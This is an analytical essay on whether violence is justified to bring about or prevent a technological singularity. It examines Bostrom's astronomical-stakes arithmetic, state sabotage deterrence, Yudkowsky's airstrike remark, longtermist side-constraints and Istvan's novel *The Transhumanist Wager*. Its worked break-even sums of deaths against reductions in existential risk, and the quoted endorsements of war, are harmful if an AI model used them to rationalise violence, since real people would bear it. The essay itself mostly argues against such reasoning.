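# Violence and the Path to a Good Technological Singularity: Instrumental and Pacifist Positions

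## What the question asks and the words it needs

The technological singularity is a predicted period of change too fast for humans to follow. Most people who expect it think it would start when machines more intelligent than people begin to improve themselves. That transition could determine what happens from then on, so people have asked what anyone is morally permitted to do to make it go well. Most answers involve research, regulation or treaties, but a few involve force.

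Those who defend force usually hold the instrumental position that violence is permissible if it is necessary and does more good than harm. Pacifists reject war or all violence, some absolutely and others because they think the conditions that would justify it are almost never met. Many people fit neither description. Some would let only states use force, and others simply expect violence to fail.

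In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge took up this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He added that no law could stop the process, because the economic and military advantage is so large that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also claimed that people can still set the initial conditions, as a small push starts an avalanche. Anyone who accepts both claims has a short time to influence an event that decides almost everything, and will wonder how forceful an intervention is allowed. Vinge's own suggestions were mild, such as human and computer teams at chess tournaments, and he admitted that the right intervention might not be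 clear.

### Words for the transition

*What is the Singularity?*, by the futurist project Transpolitica, lists four meanings of "singularity", from the disruption of a single industry by digital technology to Vinge's point beyond which nobody can foresee anything. Transpolitica itself defines the singularity as a radical break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, is over within about a decade of starting, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. In deciding whether to use force, the speed of the transition is a reason to act early, before humans lose control, but its unpredictability is a reason to doubt that any particular early act would help.

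Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Speed alone might not be enough to make a mind superintelligent. Vinge distinguished a human-level mind running very fast from a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold even if people survive. Vinge thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening prospect, since minds much like ours might live on as components in somebody else's machinery. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Ben Goertzel (2015) reports Bostrom's view that advanced AI may be a major existential risk and that governments should regulate it heavily, perhaps restricting it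 to a small set of approved researchers.

A positive singularity is a transition whose outcome is good for people and, on some views, for other minds as well. In the version described by the novelist David Brin, whom Transpolitica quotes, ordinary people also get every chance to take part in the advances, "without anything being compulsory". Brin was describing the society that follows the transition, not the transition itself. But if voluntariness is part of what makes the outcome good, forcing people through the transition would sacrifice some of the good that force was meant to secure.

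### Violence, coercion and law

Violence is physical harm to people, or destruction of property that endangers them, whoever does it. A man who shoots his neighbour commits violence, and so does a soldier who shells a town.

Coercion works through a threat. If an armed robber threatens to hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse, and she hands it over, he has coerced her without touching her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* credits Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis with shaping nearly all later work. Slightly simplified, Nozick's view is that P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something, P tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, and Q believes this and holds back at least partly for that reason. Nozick does not count direct force as coercion, or a threat that the other party defies. Some philosophers reject both exclusions,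 pointing out that police and prisons use threats and physical restraint together. The distinction is still useful, because a treaty with penalties might coerce every AI laboratory in the world without anybody getting hurt, while a threat that fails leaves its maker to choose between carrying it out and backing down.

Calling an act coercive can also imply that it is wrong. A threat makes its target worse off than some baseline, and philosophers disagree over whether the baseline is what the target could expect to happen or what the target has a right to. The same disagreement arises over AI. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety defend a policy under which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues objected that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our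 Best Option*, answered that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and the threat is self-defence. Both descriptions can fit the facts, because the two sides differ about whether a state is entitled to build such a system undisturbed. A definition of coercion will not settle that. It is clearer to call a threatened penalty coercion, whoever makes the threat, and then to argue about whether it is justified.

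Lawful force is force that states use or threaten under public rules that people can learn and avoid breaking. Police use it when they handcuff a man under a valid arrest warrant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, rests much of his case on this predictability. Officers can also use force unlawfully. John Locke held that a man may resist an officer as he would a robber if the officer breaks into his house to make an arrest he was entitled to make in the street. Lawful force can still be unjust, since governments pass bad laws.

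The idea is also harder to apply between countries. Courts and police enforce the rules inside a state, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* observes, no central authority supplies predictable, just and enforceable rules among states. A treaty can partly make up for this among the states that sign it. If one government bombs another's laboratory on its own judgement, it is using state force, but it is hard to see what makes that force lawful.

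Private violence is violence by individuals or groups without legal authority. In July 2026 a man appeared in a San Francisco court accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). If the accusation is true, the act was private violence, whatever its motive.

### Two aims that force might serve

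Someone might want to bring the transition about by using force against governments or movements that stand in its way. Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* is the usual fictional example. *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, criticises the novel for treating violence as necessary to open the path to radical transformation, and compares that belief with Bolshevism.

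Someone else might want to use force to stop a dangerous transition, by acting against people who would build superintelligence recklessly or use it to dominate everyone else. The sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss has this purpose. Such force would normally be preventive, meaning that it is used against a danger expected later, rather than pre-emptive, which means against an attack about to happen.

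Justifying the two aims requires different facts. Someone who wants to force the transition through must show that it would be good and that its opponents would otherwise block or fatally delay it. Someone who wants to stop a project must show that the project would probably succeed, that its success would be a disaster, and that nobody else would soon repeat it. Evidence for one case is often evidence against the other, because signs that superintelligence is dangerous weaken the argument for forcing the transition through.

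People can want to stop a dangerous singularity and still want a good one. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would jointly limit AI, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best humans, and continue towards superintelligence only once they can trust it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the delay as the way to get the benefits. Some other proposals combine the two aims. A pivotal act is one action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, usually by stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. Whoever performed the act or held the power might block rival projects and bring about the transition they wanted.

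### Necessary, sufficient, permissible, likely

Force is necessary for a good outcome if no good outcome is possible without it, and sufficient if it secures one by itself. Write *p* for the chance of a good transition if somebody uses force and *q* for the chance under the best peaceful alternative. Strict necessity means *q* = 0, and sufficiency means *p* = 1. Few real arguments involve values close to either. If *p* were 50 per cent and *q* 40 per cent, force would be neither necessary nor sufficient, but it would raise the chance of a good transition by ten percentage points. Those figures don't include the deaths and disorder it would cause. Comparing force with doing nothing, instead of with the best peaceful alternative, understates *q* and makes force look more necessary than it is.

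Calling violence permissible is a moral judgment, and it doesn't follow from violence being necessary or likely. An absolute pacifist can accept that only violence would work and still refuse to use it. Predicting that violence is likely doesn't imply approving of it.

Readers often confuse the last two. *The Artilect War*, by Hugo de Garis, forecasts violence but does not call for it. De Garis predicted that people who want to build godlike machines ("Cosmists") and people who want to forbid them ("Terrans") would fight a war late this century that kills billions, after a period of assassinations and sabotage. He presented each camp's reasoning as its members would, including the Terran argument that killing a few million Cosmists would be better than losing the whole species. That passage looks like advocacy when quoted alone, but de Garis was directing an artificial-brain project when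 he wrote it. He described himself as "highly ambivalent" and said he feared for his grandchildren.

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to prevent the same mistake. They noted that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said they hoped their own story would not come true. The disclaimer was needed because the scenario includes a period of geopolitical danger. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains this period with a nuclear analogy, in which a country about to fall permanently behind either surrenders or tries "some desperate gambit" against its rival's programme.

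Sometimes writers themselves cause the confusion between forecasting and endorsing. When Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made their case for sabotage threats in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that it kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja also do both. They forecast that rational states without cooperative arrangements will escalate, and they endorse disruption on one condition, writing that it "would clearly be warranted" if a rival's AIs were engineering the next generation by themselves.

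### Conditional endorsements and how to test them

A conditional endorsement has the form "if C, then force is permissible". Accepting it does not commit anyone to force until someone also shows that C is true. For example, a surgeon who says that amputation would be right if the infection reached the bone has not yet recommended amputation.

There are two ways to disagree with the claim that force would be justified if C. An absolute pacifist rejects the conditional whatever C is, while a sceptic can accept it but deny that C holds or that anyone could find out. Someone who asserts the conditional still accepts that some state of the world would justify force. And because "if C" is weaker than "only if C", a person who endorses force under one condition has not ruled it out under others. The conditional also doesn't specify who may act. A reader can agree that force would be justified for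 a state acting under a treaty without agreeing that it would be justified for an individual with a petrol bomb.

The first of four tests for judging such a claim is how clearly its author defines C. Critics of Hendrycks and Khoja said their scheme lacks red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. The two replied that they had named one, an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI assists people. They added that deterrence can work without exact thresholds, just as laws can work with words like "reasonable", though they conceded that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations. This is a fair defence of vagueness in a threat, since a rival unsure of the line may keep well back from it, but a poor one in a justification, because anyone who wants to use force can announce that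 a vaguely defined C has arrived, and nobody can show otherwise.

A conditional endorsement also raises the question of who decides that C holds. Immanuel Kant objected that, without a state, no judge can give a verdict with rightful force when people dispute their rights. Conditional endorsements addressed to everyone recreate that situation, with each reader as judge. States are not obviously better placed. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that rivals would sabotage a project when they *perceive* it as an imminent threat, so the judge would be a competitor relying on intelligence reports. Rehman and his colleagues warned that poor information could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say that it comes from the race for superintelligence itself, with or without their policy. Even if they are right, someone still has to judge whether C holds.

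The more likely C is to hold, the closer the claim is to a plan rather than a philosophical exercise. Conditions in this debate tend to have several parts. C might require, for example, that a project would succeed, that its product would escape control, that no peaceful means would stop it and that force would. If each part had an even chance and the parts were independent, C would hold about 6 per cent of the time. The parts are surely not independent, but the example shows how a person can find each one plausible and the whole improbable. Other conditions are much more likely to be met. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If they are right, those companies are planning to bring about the condition that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a trigger.

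Lastly, stating the claim may change what people do, which is the purpose of a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behaviour, and they expect a state that hears the warning to choose safer methods. The state might instead protect its project better and speed it up. People whom nobody was trying to deter also hear the claim. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that states enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In the comments on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one person recalled being told that this was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. Another, who works in Washington policy circles, did not see why it was a gaffe. He wrote that in those circles the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force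 against it.

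## The argument that very large stakes can justify force

The instrumental position needs an argument that leads from the size of the stakes to permission to hurt somebody. In outline it goes like this:

1. A good transition to superintelligence, or the avoidance of a disastrous one, is worth an enormous amount.
2. Some particular use of force would make that outcome more likely.
3. No gentler means would make it as likely.
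4. Enough good done to others can outweigh harm to some people, even when the harm is violence.
5. So this use of force is justified.

A utilitarian and a pacifist could agree on whether force would help and whether something gentler would help as much, since these are questions of fact. They would disagree about the moral premises. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being that results, so they accept that good can outweigh harm. Those who count possible future people also accept that the outcome is worth an enormous amount, while those who count only people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, usually put the value lower. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists among them reject the fourth premise, while threshold deontologists accept it once enough is at stake. Some philosophers also deny that small benefits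 to very many people can together outweigh a grave harm to a few.

The list leaves open whether force would raise the chance of a good outcome by enough to make up for the harm. People who address this question usually say that when the stakes are large enough, almost any increase would make up for the harm. The calculations behind this answer come from Nick Bostrom, who mostly used them to compare charitable projects.

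### How much the future is worth

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives an advanced civilisation could support. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, so every second of delay in settling it means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives a second.

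Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety far more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. A one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A total utilitarian who accepts this has almost no reason to use force merely to bring the transition forward, but may have a very strong reason to prevent a disastrous one. Someone who wants to force the transition through would have to claim that its opponents could block it permanently. Bostrom later classified permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that stops technological change.

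The case for haste is stronger for utilitarians who care only about existing people. Bostrom points out that people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive, so on this view speed has to be balanced against safety.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also gives an estimate that does not depend on space travel or simulated minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

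Such numbers led him to maxipok, a rule he had first proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002): maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't mention means, so someone who followed it to the letter would kill a million people whenever that gave the best chance of an OK outcome, however small the improvement.

In both papers, Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He recommends it for setting priorities, so that people who want to help humanity don't spend their effort on projects that feel good and achieve little. His calculations also depend on the assumptions that lives have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when a life occurs. He states these assumptions but does not try to prove them. In 2003 he addressed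 his conclusion to "standard utilitarians" and wrote that views with non-utilitarian elements might or might not lead to the same conclusion. He does defend pre-emptive force by states in one extreme case, where he supposes that inaction would lead to catastrophe with high probability.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and ignore future generations. An act that kills 1 million people breaks even if it saves 1 million on average, which means that it has to cut the probability of extinction by

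1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percentage points. That would take a risk of 10 per cent down to 9.9875 per cent. If the 10¹⁶ possible future lives count as well, the act breaks even at a reduction of one in ten billion.

Nobody could detect a change of 0.0125 percentage points in existential risk. When Bostrom surveyed estimates of the total risk this century, they were typically between 10 and 20 per cent, and he warned that they rest heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. Anyone who claims that an act of violence would lower the risk by 0.0125 points is relying on a theory of how events would unfold.

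The reduction in risk also has to be compared with what the best peaceful alternative would achieve. Suppose an act of force would cut the risk by a full percentage point, eighty times the break-even figure, and a treaty would cut it by 0.99 points without killing anyone. Force would then save only 800,000 more lives than the treaty in expectation, from the extra 0.01 points, and would kill a million people.

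So far we have assumed that force lowers the risk. Suppose instead that it could lower or raise the risk by one percentage point, and would kill a million people either way. The table shows the average net number of lives saved or lost for slightly different odds that force lowers the risk.

| Chance of lowering the risk | Chance of raising it | Counting 8 billion lives | Counting 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
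| 51% | 49% | 600,000 saved | about 2 trillion saved |
| 50% | 50% | 1 million lost | 1 million lost |
| 49% | 51% | 2.6 million lost | about 2 trillion lost |

When only living people count, the act breaks even if its chance of helping is 50.625 per cent. Lowering that estimate from 51 to 49 per cent turns a justified act into a disaster. When future people count too, the million deaths barely affect the total, and whether the act is justified depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely to help than to backfire. Large stakes therefore count as strongly against an act that would probably backfire as they do in favour of one that would probably help.

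Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would also raise or lower existential risk, and that this indirect effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. If so, the same should apply to killing, and someone who knows how many people an act would kill still knows very little about whether it does good on balance.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They consider a similar doubt about peaceful work, the objection that nobody can tell whether efforts to improve the far future help or harm. They answer that it would be too pessimistic to think that money spent on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems reasonable for research grants, but the same claim is harder to make about violence, which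 can discredit a cause, provoke retaliation or drive the work it was meant to stop into secrecy.

Greaves and MacAskill also imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the coming scientific and industrial revolutions and might have tried to spread Christianity, "perhaps by violence". They would have been wrong about both the goal and the method. Greaves and MacAskill do not think such ignorance defeats expected-value reasoning, since a careful person can include a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of. But acting on a mistaken goal does more harm when the method is violence, because a holy war kills people, while a misdirected grant mostly wastes money.

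The argument faces another difficulty when the stakes are astronomical and the probabilities tiny. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Similarly, if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, an act that killed a million people would break even in expected lives if it had a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, but it would almost certainly kill them for no gain.

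Greaves and MacAskill call this worry about "fanaticism" one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively conclude that it doesn't. Rejecting fanaticism also has unwelcome implications. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whom they cite, consider a series of gambles that starts with a modest certain benefit. Each gamble is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offers a far larger prize. Anyone who stops before the last gamble must at some step refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill add that a whole society can often change the odds by more than one in a million, while one person's contribution may change them by one in ten billion. An individual considering violence is usually in the second position, and so has much less excuse for relying on the size of the prize.

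### Whether good may outweigh violence

Threshold deontologists forbid killing the innocent in ordinary cases. But *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* observes that moderate views of this kind let even the most serious constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. How much these views protect the innocent depends on what counts towards the threshold.

Suppose a killing is permissible only if it saves at least a thousand lives. An act that kills a million people must then save at least a billion. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the act has to cut the risk of extinction by at least 12.5 percentage points, which very few acts could plausibly do. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a cut of 0.00001 percentage points is enough, and the threshold rules out hardly any act. Threshold deontologists can avoid that result by giving possible people less weight, or by requiring that disaster be nearly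 certain without the act. Anyone who appeals to a threshold to justify force should say which of these responses they reject and why.

Philosophers who refuse to add up small benefits across people object at a different point. At the original break-even figure, a million deaths lower each living person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by 1 in 8,000. If a lottery picked the victims from everyone alive, each person's chance of being chosen would also be 1 in 8,000, which would cancel the benefit. But the victims of violence are particular people, such as soldiers or employees, and each could complain that they lose their life to make everyone else very slightly safer.

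Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits would excuse people from duties they plainly have. A Briton's decision whether to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any other given person, as does a decision to vote or cut carbon emissions. These are good examples, but Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of them involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Killing identified people is even less like voting than failing to save them is. In a working paper on this dispute, Karri Heikkinen advises defenders of strong longtermism to argue directly against views that rule out adding up small benefits, instead of trying to accommodate them.

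The principle Greaves and MacAskill used in 2021 to argue from what is best to what people ought to do cannot support force. Under this principle, a person ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor and "there are no serious side-constraints". A side-constraint is a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a good end, such as a ban on killing, and violence against people is about as clear a breach of a serious side-constraint as there is. Greaves and MacAskill apply the principle to choices about careers and charitable giving, which don't require anyone to breach a side-constraint. *Staking Our Future*, a paper by Andreas Mogensen, states the principle behind their argument in a stronger form that could support force, because constraints themselves tend to become insignificant under it when the stakes are high.

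### Torres, Pinker and the longtermist replies

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks the reasoning is dangerous whatever its proponents intend. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres asks, if the end is a future of 10⁵⁸ blissful simulated people, "would any means be off-limits?" The essay cites Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar sympathetic to longtermism, who worried that political leaders might excuse atrocities if they took Bostrom's calculations seriously. Torres later told the magazine Farsight that true believers could use longtermism to justify "extreme measures, including violence".

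The psychologist Steven Pinker had already criticized utopian ideologies more generally, including Nazism, Communism and militant religion. The blog Daughter Number Three (2011) quotes him as saying that such ideologies set up a "pernicious utilitarian calculus" in which a utopia where everyone is happy forever has infinite value, so no number of victims is too many. Arnold Kling's *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies* quotes a passage in which Pinker adds that opponents come to look infinitely evil, because only they stand in the way of a perfect world.

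If utopia is infinitely good, then every act with any chance of bringing it about has infinite expected value, including a peaceful one, so comparing expected values can't favour violence over persuasion. Bostrom's figures are finite, so they allow comparisons and imply a limit on the harm they could justify, but that limit is so high that it would make little difference to the victims. Pinker's remark about opponents also applies to astronomical waste. Someone could come to see an ordinary regulator as the worst killer in history if they believed that 10²⁹ lives are lost with each second of delay and forgot that Bostrom ranks safety far above speed.

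Torres is less fair to what Bostrom wrote. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should take the first four places on a list of priorities, but omits the opening words that limit the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also claims that Bostrom's example justifies sacrificing billions of living people for a tiny reduction in risk. But the example compares the value of reducing risk with the value of saving lives, and most people think that killing someone is very different from declining to save them. The criticism does succeed against a strict utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's assumptions, because such a person has trouble distinguishing the two.

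Torres acknowledges that some longtermists want constraints. Greaves and MacAskill ask in a footnote whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term results. They think it would not, because absolute or nearly absolute constraints are much more plausible for acts this grave, and because in almost all cases some other option achieves a similar amount of long-term good without violating them. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

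The claim about alternatives contradicts the view that force is necessary. It may well be right, but it is supported by one historical example, and "almost all" lets someone claim an exception. The appeal to near-absolute limits contradicts the view that good can outweigh violence of this kind, and it would hold even if no alternative existed. A strict utilitarian could not make this appeal.

MacAskill restated the position after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement MacAskill helped to start that aims to do as much good as possible. MacAskill wrote that the movement had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that its members should oppose "the ends justify the means" reasoning. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*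 (2022), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, raised the question of how a movement with utilitarian origins could accurately say this.

MacAskill had given an answer earlier that year in *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that naive calculations favouring a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to harm people even when that would have the best results. A utilitarian can accept the first point, because it is about how often people miscalculate. Toby Ord gives another practical reason in *The Precipice* (2020), warning that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole effort to protect humanity's future. Neither practical reason would stop someone convinced that their case was the exception, but MacAskill's second point, a side-constraint against harm, would, because it applies even when the calculation is right.

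## Force against people who would block the transition

Jethro Knights, the hero of Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013), accepts no such side-constraint. He is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits, and he conquers the world because its governments and churches oppose him. The novel is more about life extension and copying minds into computers than about superintelligence, but anyone who expects a singularity to bring the same benefits could reason about its opponents as Knights does.

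### The novel as an argument

As a young journalist, Knights nearly steps on a landmine in a war zone. He decides that everyone now has to choose between dying eventually and trying to live indefinitely, which is the wager of the title. Any choice that doesn't protect and extend your life is "a betrayal of that life", in a speech that the futurist David Wood quotes in dw2's *A muscular new kid on the block* (2013). Knights also wants to be an "omnipotender", someone who contends for omnipotence, and his first law of transhumanism is to safeguard your own existence above all else. Put as an argument, the plot goes roughly like this:

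1. Anyone who loves life should try to live indefinitely.
2. Scientists could soon make that possible if nobody stopped them.
3. People who stop them are therefore killing everyone who would otherwise have lived.
4. People may use force against those who are killing them.
5. Somebody will always want to stop the research again, so transhumanists must rule the world.

Wood compares the wager with Blaise Pascal's argument that people should take up Christian belief because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of Pascal reply that there are many possible gods, each of whom might want something different, so people can't use the wager to decide what to do. Knights's wager has a similar problem. It is a reason to support life-extension research, but not a reason to choose war over patience, and a man who puts his own survival first has an obvious reason to stay out of wars.

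His ambition to be all-powerful creates another problem. A mostly admiring reviewer for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argued that if two people's desires conflicted, whoever was further ahead would have to eliminate the other. This would continue until only one person was left, so no one else would have any chance of immortality.

Istvan gives Knights enemies whom most readers would want to fight. In the novel's America, politicians from the religious right ban stem cell therapy, human enhancement and life-extension research. *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, recounts most of the plot. Thugs working for a preacher called Reverend Belinas behead a leading scientist, with the government's silent complicity. Preston Langmore, the movement's soft-spoken leader, cannot protect its members, so Knights takes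 over. When the government threatens mass repression, Knights escapes and builds Transhumania, a floating city where his scientists also develop weapons. The world's combined navies attack the city and lose.

Knights then goes on the offensive, destroying the Vatican with missiles and killing the Pope and hundreds of worshippers. Rick Searle, who writes the blog Utopia or Dystopia, lists Notre-Dame, the Kremlin, the Kaaba and the Wailing Wall among the other targets. Knights threatens a "systematic humanicide" of everyone who defies him and sets up a world dictatorship with compulsory education and restrictions on reproduction. Even peaceful people may have no secure right to life, because the regime judges them by their usefulness.

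### Where defence becomes aggression

Knights's defence becomes aggression after the sea battle, when he has beaten the navies and attacks the rest of the world anyway. Gennady Stolyarov, in a review for the IEET, supported Knights's actions for most of the book because Belinas's side had started the violence, and he thought transhumanists could retaliate as they would against any murderers. But he thought the conquest wasn't necessary for Transhumania's defence. By then, it could have killed only the people who attacked it or planned the attacks, leaving everyone else unable to harm it and free to accept life extension in their own time. Stolyarov would have preferred an ending in which people in the old nations replace the leaders who persecuted scientists, and the new leaders decide to trade with Transhumania.

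According to Prisco, Knights would answer that other people started the war and that he warned the population to leave the target areas. This addresses who began the war but doesn't show what he was entitled to do once he had won. Prisco was more troubled that Knights treats other people as expendable and would commit mass murder on a genocidal scale if he had to. He called Knights a fundamentalist like Belinas. Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Istvan for *The Transhumanist Wager Is A Choice We’ll All Have To Make* (2013), loved the first half of the novel and disliked much of the second.

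The plot also makes the claim that blocking research amounts to killing look stronger than it is. Belinas's followers murder scientists, so a reader can approve of Knights fighting back without accepting that claim. If a legislature instead banned the research after a fair vote, and nobody attacked anyone, people might die who could have lived, and the ban might be a terrible mistake, but the legislators would not be doing what an assassin does. Justifying force against them would require an argument that the novel doesn't contain.

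Chris Armstrong (2013), who loves the novel, defends Knights in *Book Review* by pointing to his circumstances. Governments in the story have declared war on transhumanists, imprisoned and killed them, and seized their property. Armstrong doesn't claim that this justifies every tactic, but he argues that transhumanists wouldn't be as authoritarian as Knights in normal circumstances, and he reads the novel as a cautionary tale about what religious extremists might provoke. This is a fair defence of transhumanists but a weaker one of Knights, because persecution can explain why a man became a tyrant without giving him any right to be one. Armstrong also suspects that readers dislike Knights more for what he says than for what he does, and would mind the same actions less if he explained them less bluntly. If he is right, that is a reason to be careful with fictional wars, since the explanations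 reveal that Knights regards other people as disposable.

### Whether force would bring the transition closer

Knights wins because his scientists invent better weapons than the rest of the world put together. Without that advantage, the case for attacking opponents depends on whether force would speed up the technology, and Searle argues that it wouldn't. Considering the comparison with Bolshevism, he notes that the Bolsheviks wanted to industrialise, which other countries had already done, and faced a nobility and clergy who opposed it. A strong state could copy a known process and crush the classes in its way, though with terrible loss of life. By Searle's figure, Stalin's collectivisation of agriculture alone killed at least five million people.

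Searle finds neither condition today. Biotechnology, robotics and AI are advancing in many countries at about the same time, so there is no finished model for a revolutionary government to copy. People also don't divide over technology along lines of class or religion, so there is no obvious group to overthrow. He thinks violence can protect people who already belong to an alliance but cannot create anything new.

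This argument is persuasive when many countries permit the research, but much less so if a world government banned it everywhere. Such a ban would be close to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Even then, overthrowing the government would only remove the ban. The research would still have to be done, and a war might have destroyed the laboratories and killed the people needed to do it.

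Searle also expects a backlash. He thinks real transhumanists could lose funding and political support because of a novel whose hero destroys the holy places of several religions, and that those living in countries such as Saudi Arabia could be in danger. He thinks Istvan probably shortened his readers' lives by publishing it. This last claim is hard to check, and I know of no sign that the self-published novel had so large an effect. But actual violence could plausibly cause such a backlash, because it is much harder to ignore than a book.

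Wood raises four objections to the wager and to any equally single-minded project. People who pursue greatness may lose the goodness they already have, and they have obligations to their families and communities. They may also antagonise possible allies, and they may be wrong about what science can deliver. Knights confronts all four objections in the novel, which Wood read with a mixture of horror and admiration. The last two bear most directly on force. The victims will have died for nothing if the science fails, and violence may turn doubters into enemies if the science would have succeeded slowly. Wood's own "transhumanist wager" is to work harder at building bridges.

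### How far Istvan agrees with his hero

It would be unfair to treat everything Knights does as Istvan's recommendation. Istvan told Prisco that he wanted to draw young people to careers in science, and he has accepted that Knights arguably goes too far in some ways. Still, the two have much in common. Istvan really did almost step on a landmine, in Vietnam. In a 2013 post on Danaylov's site, he wrote that his time in war zones convinced him that human life should be preserved indefinitely, "at any cost". He described Knights's eventual immortality as a victory for all of civilization.

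His later statements about war vary. During his campaign for the 2016 presidential election, an interviewer asked him about the legitimacy of war for the transhumanist cause. He answered in BioEdge's *A transhumanist in conversation* that supporters of many life-changing movements "would fight for their beliefs if threatened". This claim is about defence, and Stolyarov could accept it if the threat were violent.

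Istvan went further in a 2024 essay for Merion West, *When We're Overly Optimistic about the Pace of Life Extension Research*, which warns that people will probably remain mortal for centuries unless far more money and scientists go into the field. Mind Matters' *Should We Worry About Where Transhumanism Is Heading?* (2024) reproduces the passage that caused alarm, in which Istvan calls "extreme utilitarian acts" philosophically justified, including theft "and even starting wars", so long as they seem reasonable and tangible ways of speeding up life extension.

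This endorsement is conditional, but the condition is loose, because acts only have to *seem* reasonable and Istvan doesn't say to whom. The passage also goes well beyond his earlier answer, since starting a war is different from fighting one. The condition isn't very demanding if a utilitarian applies it. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease or old age, so someone who believed that a war would bring the end of ageing forward by a year might accept tens of millions of deaths. But Istvan's own views suggest such a war would rarely pass his test. He thinks progress depends on work and resources, and in the BioEdge interview he complained that America spends trillions on far-off wars and very little on longevity.

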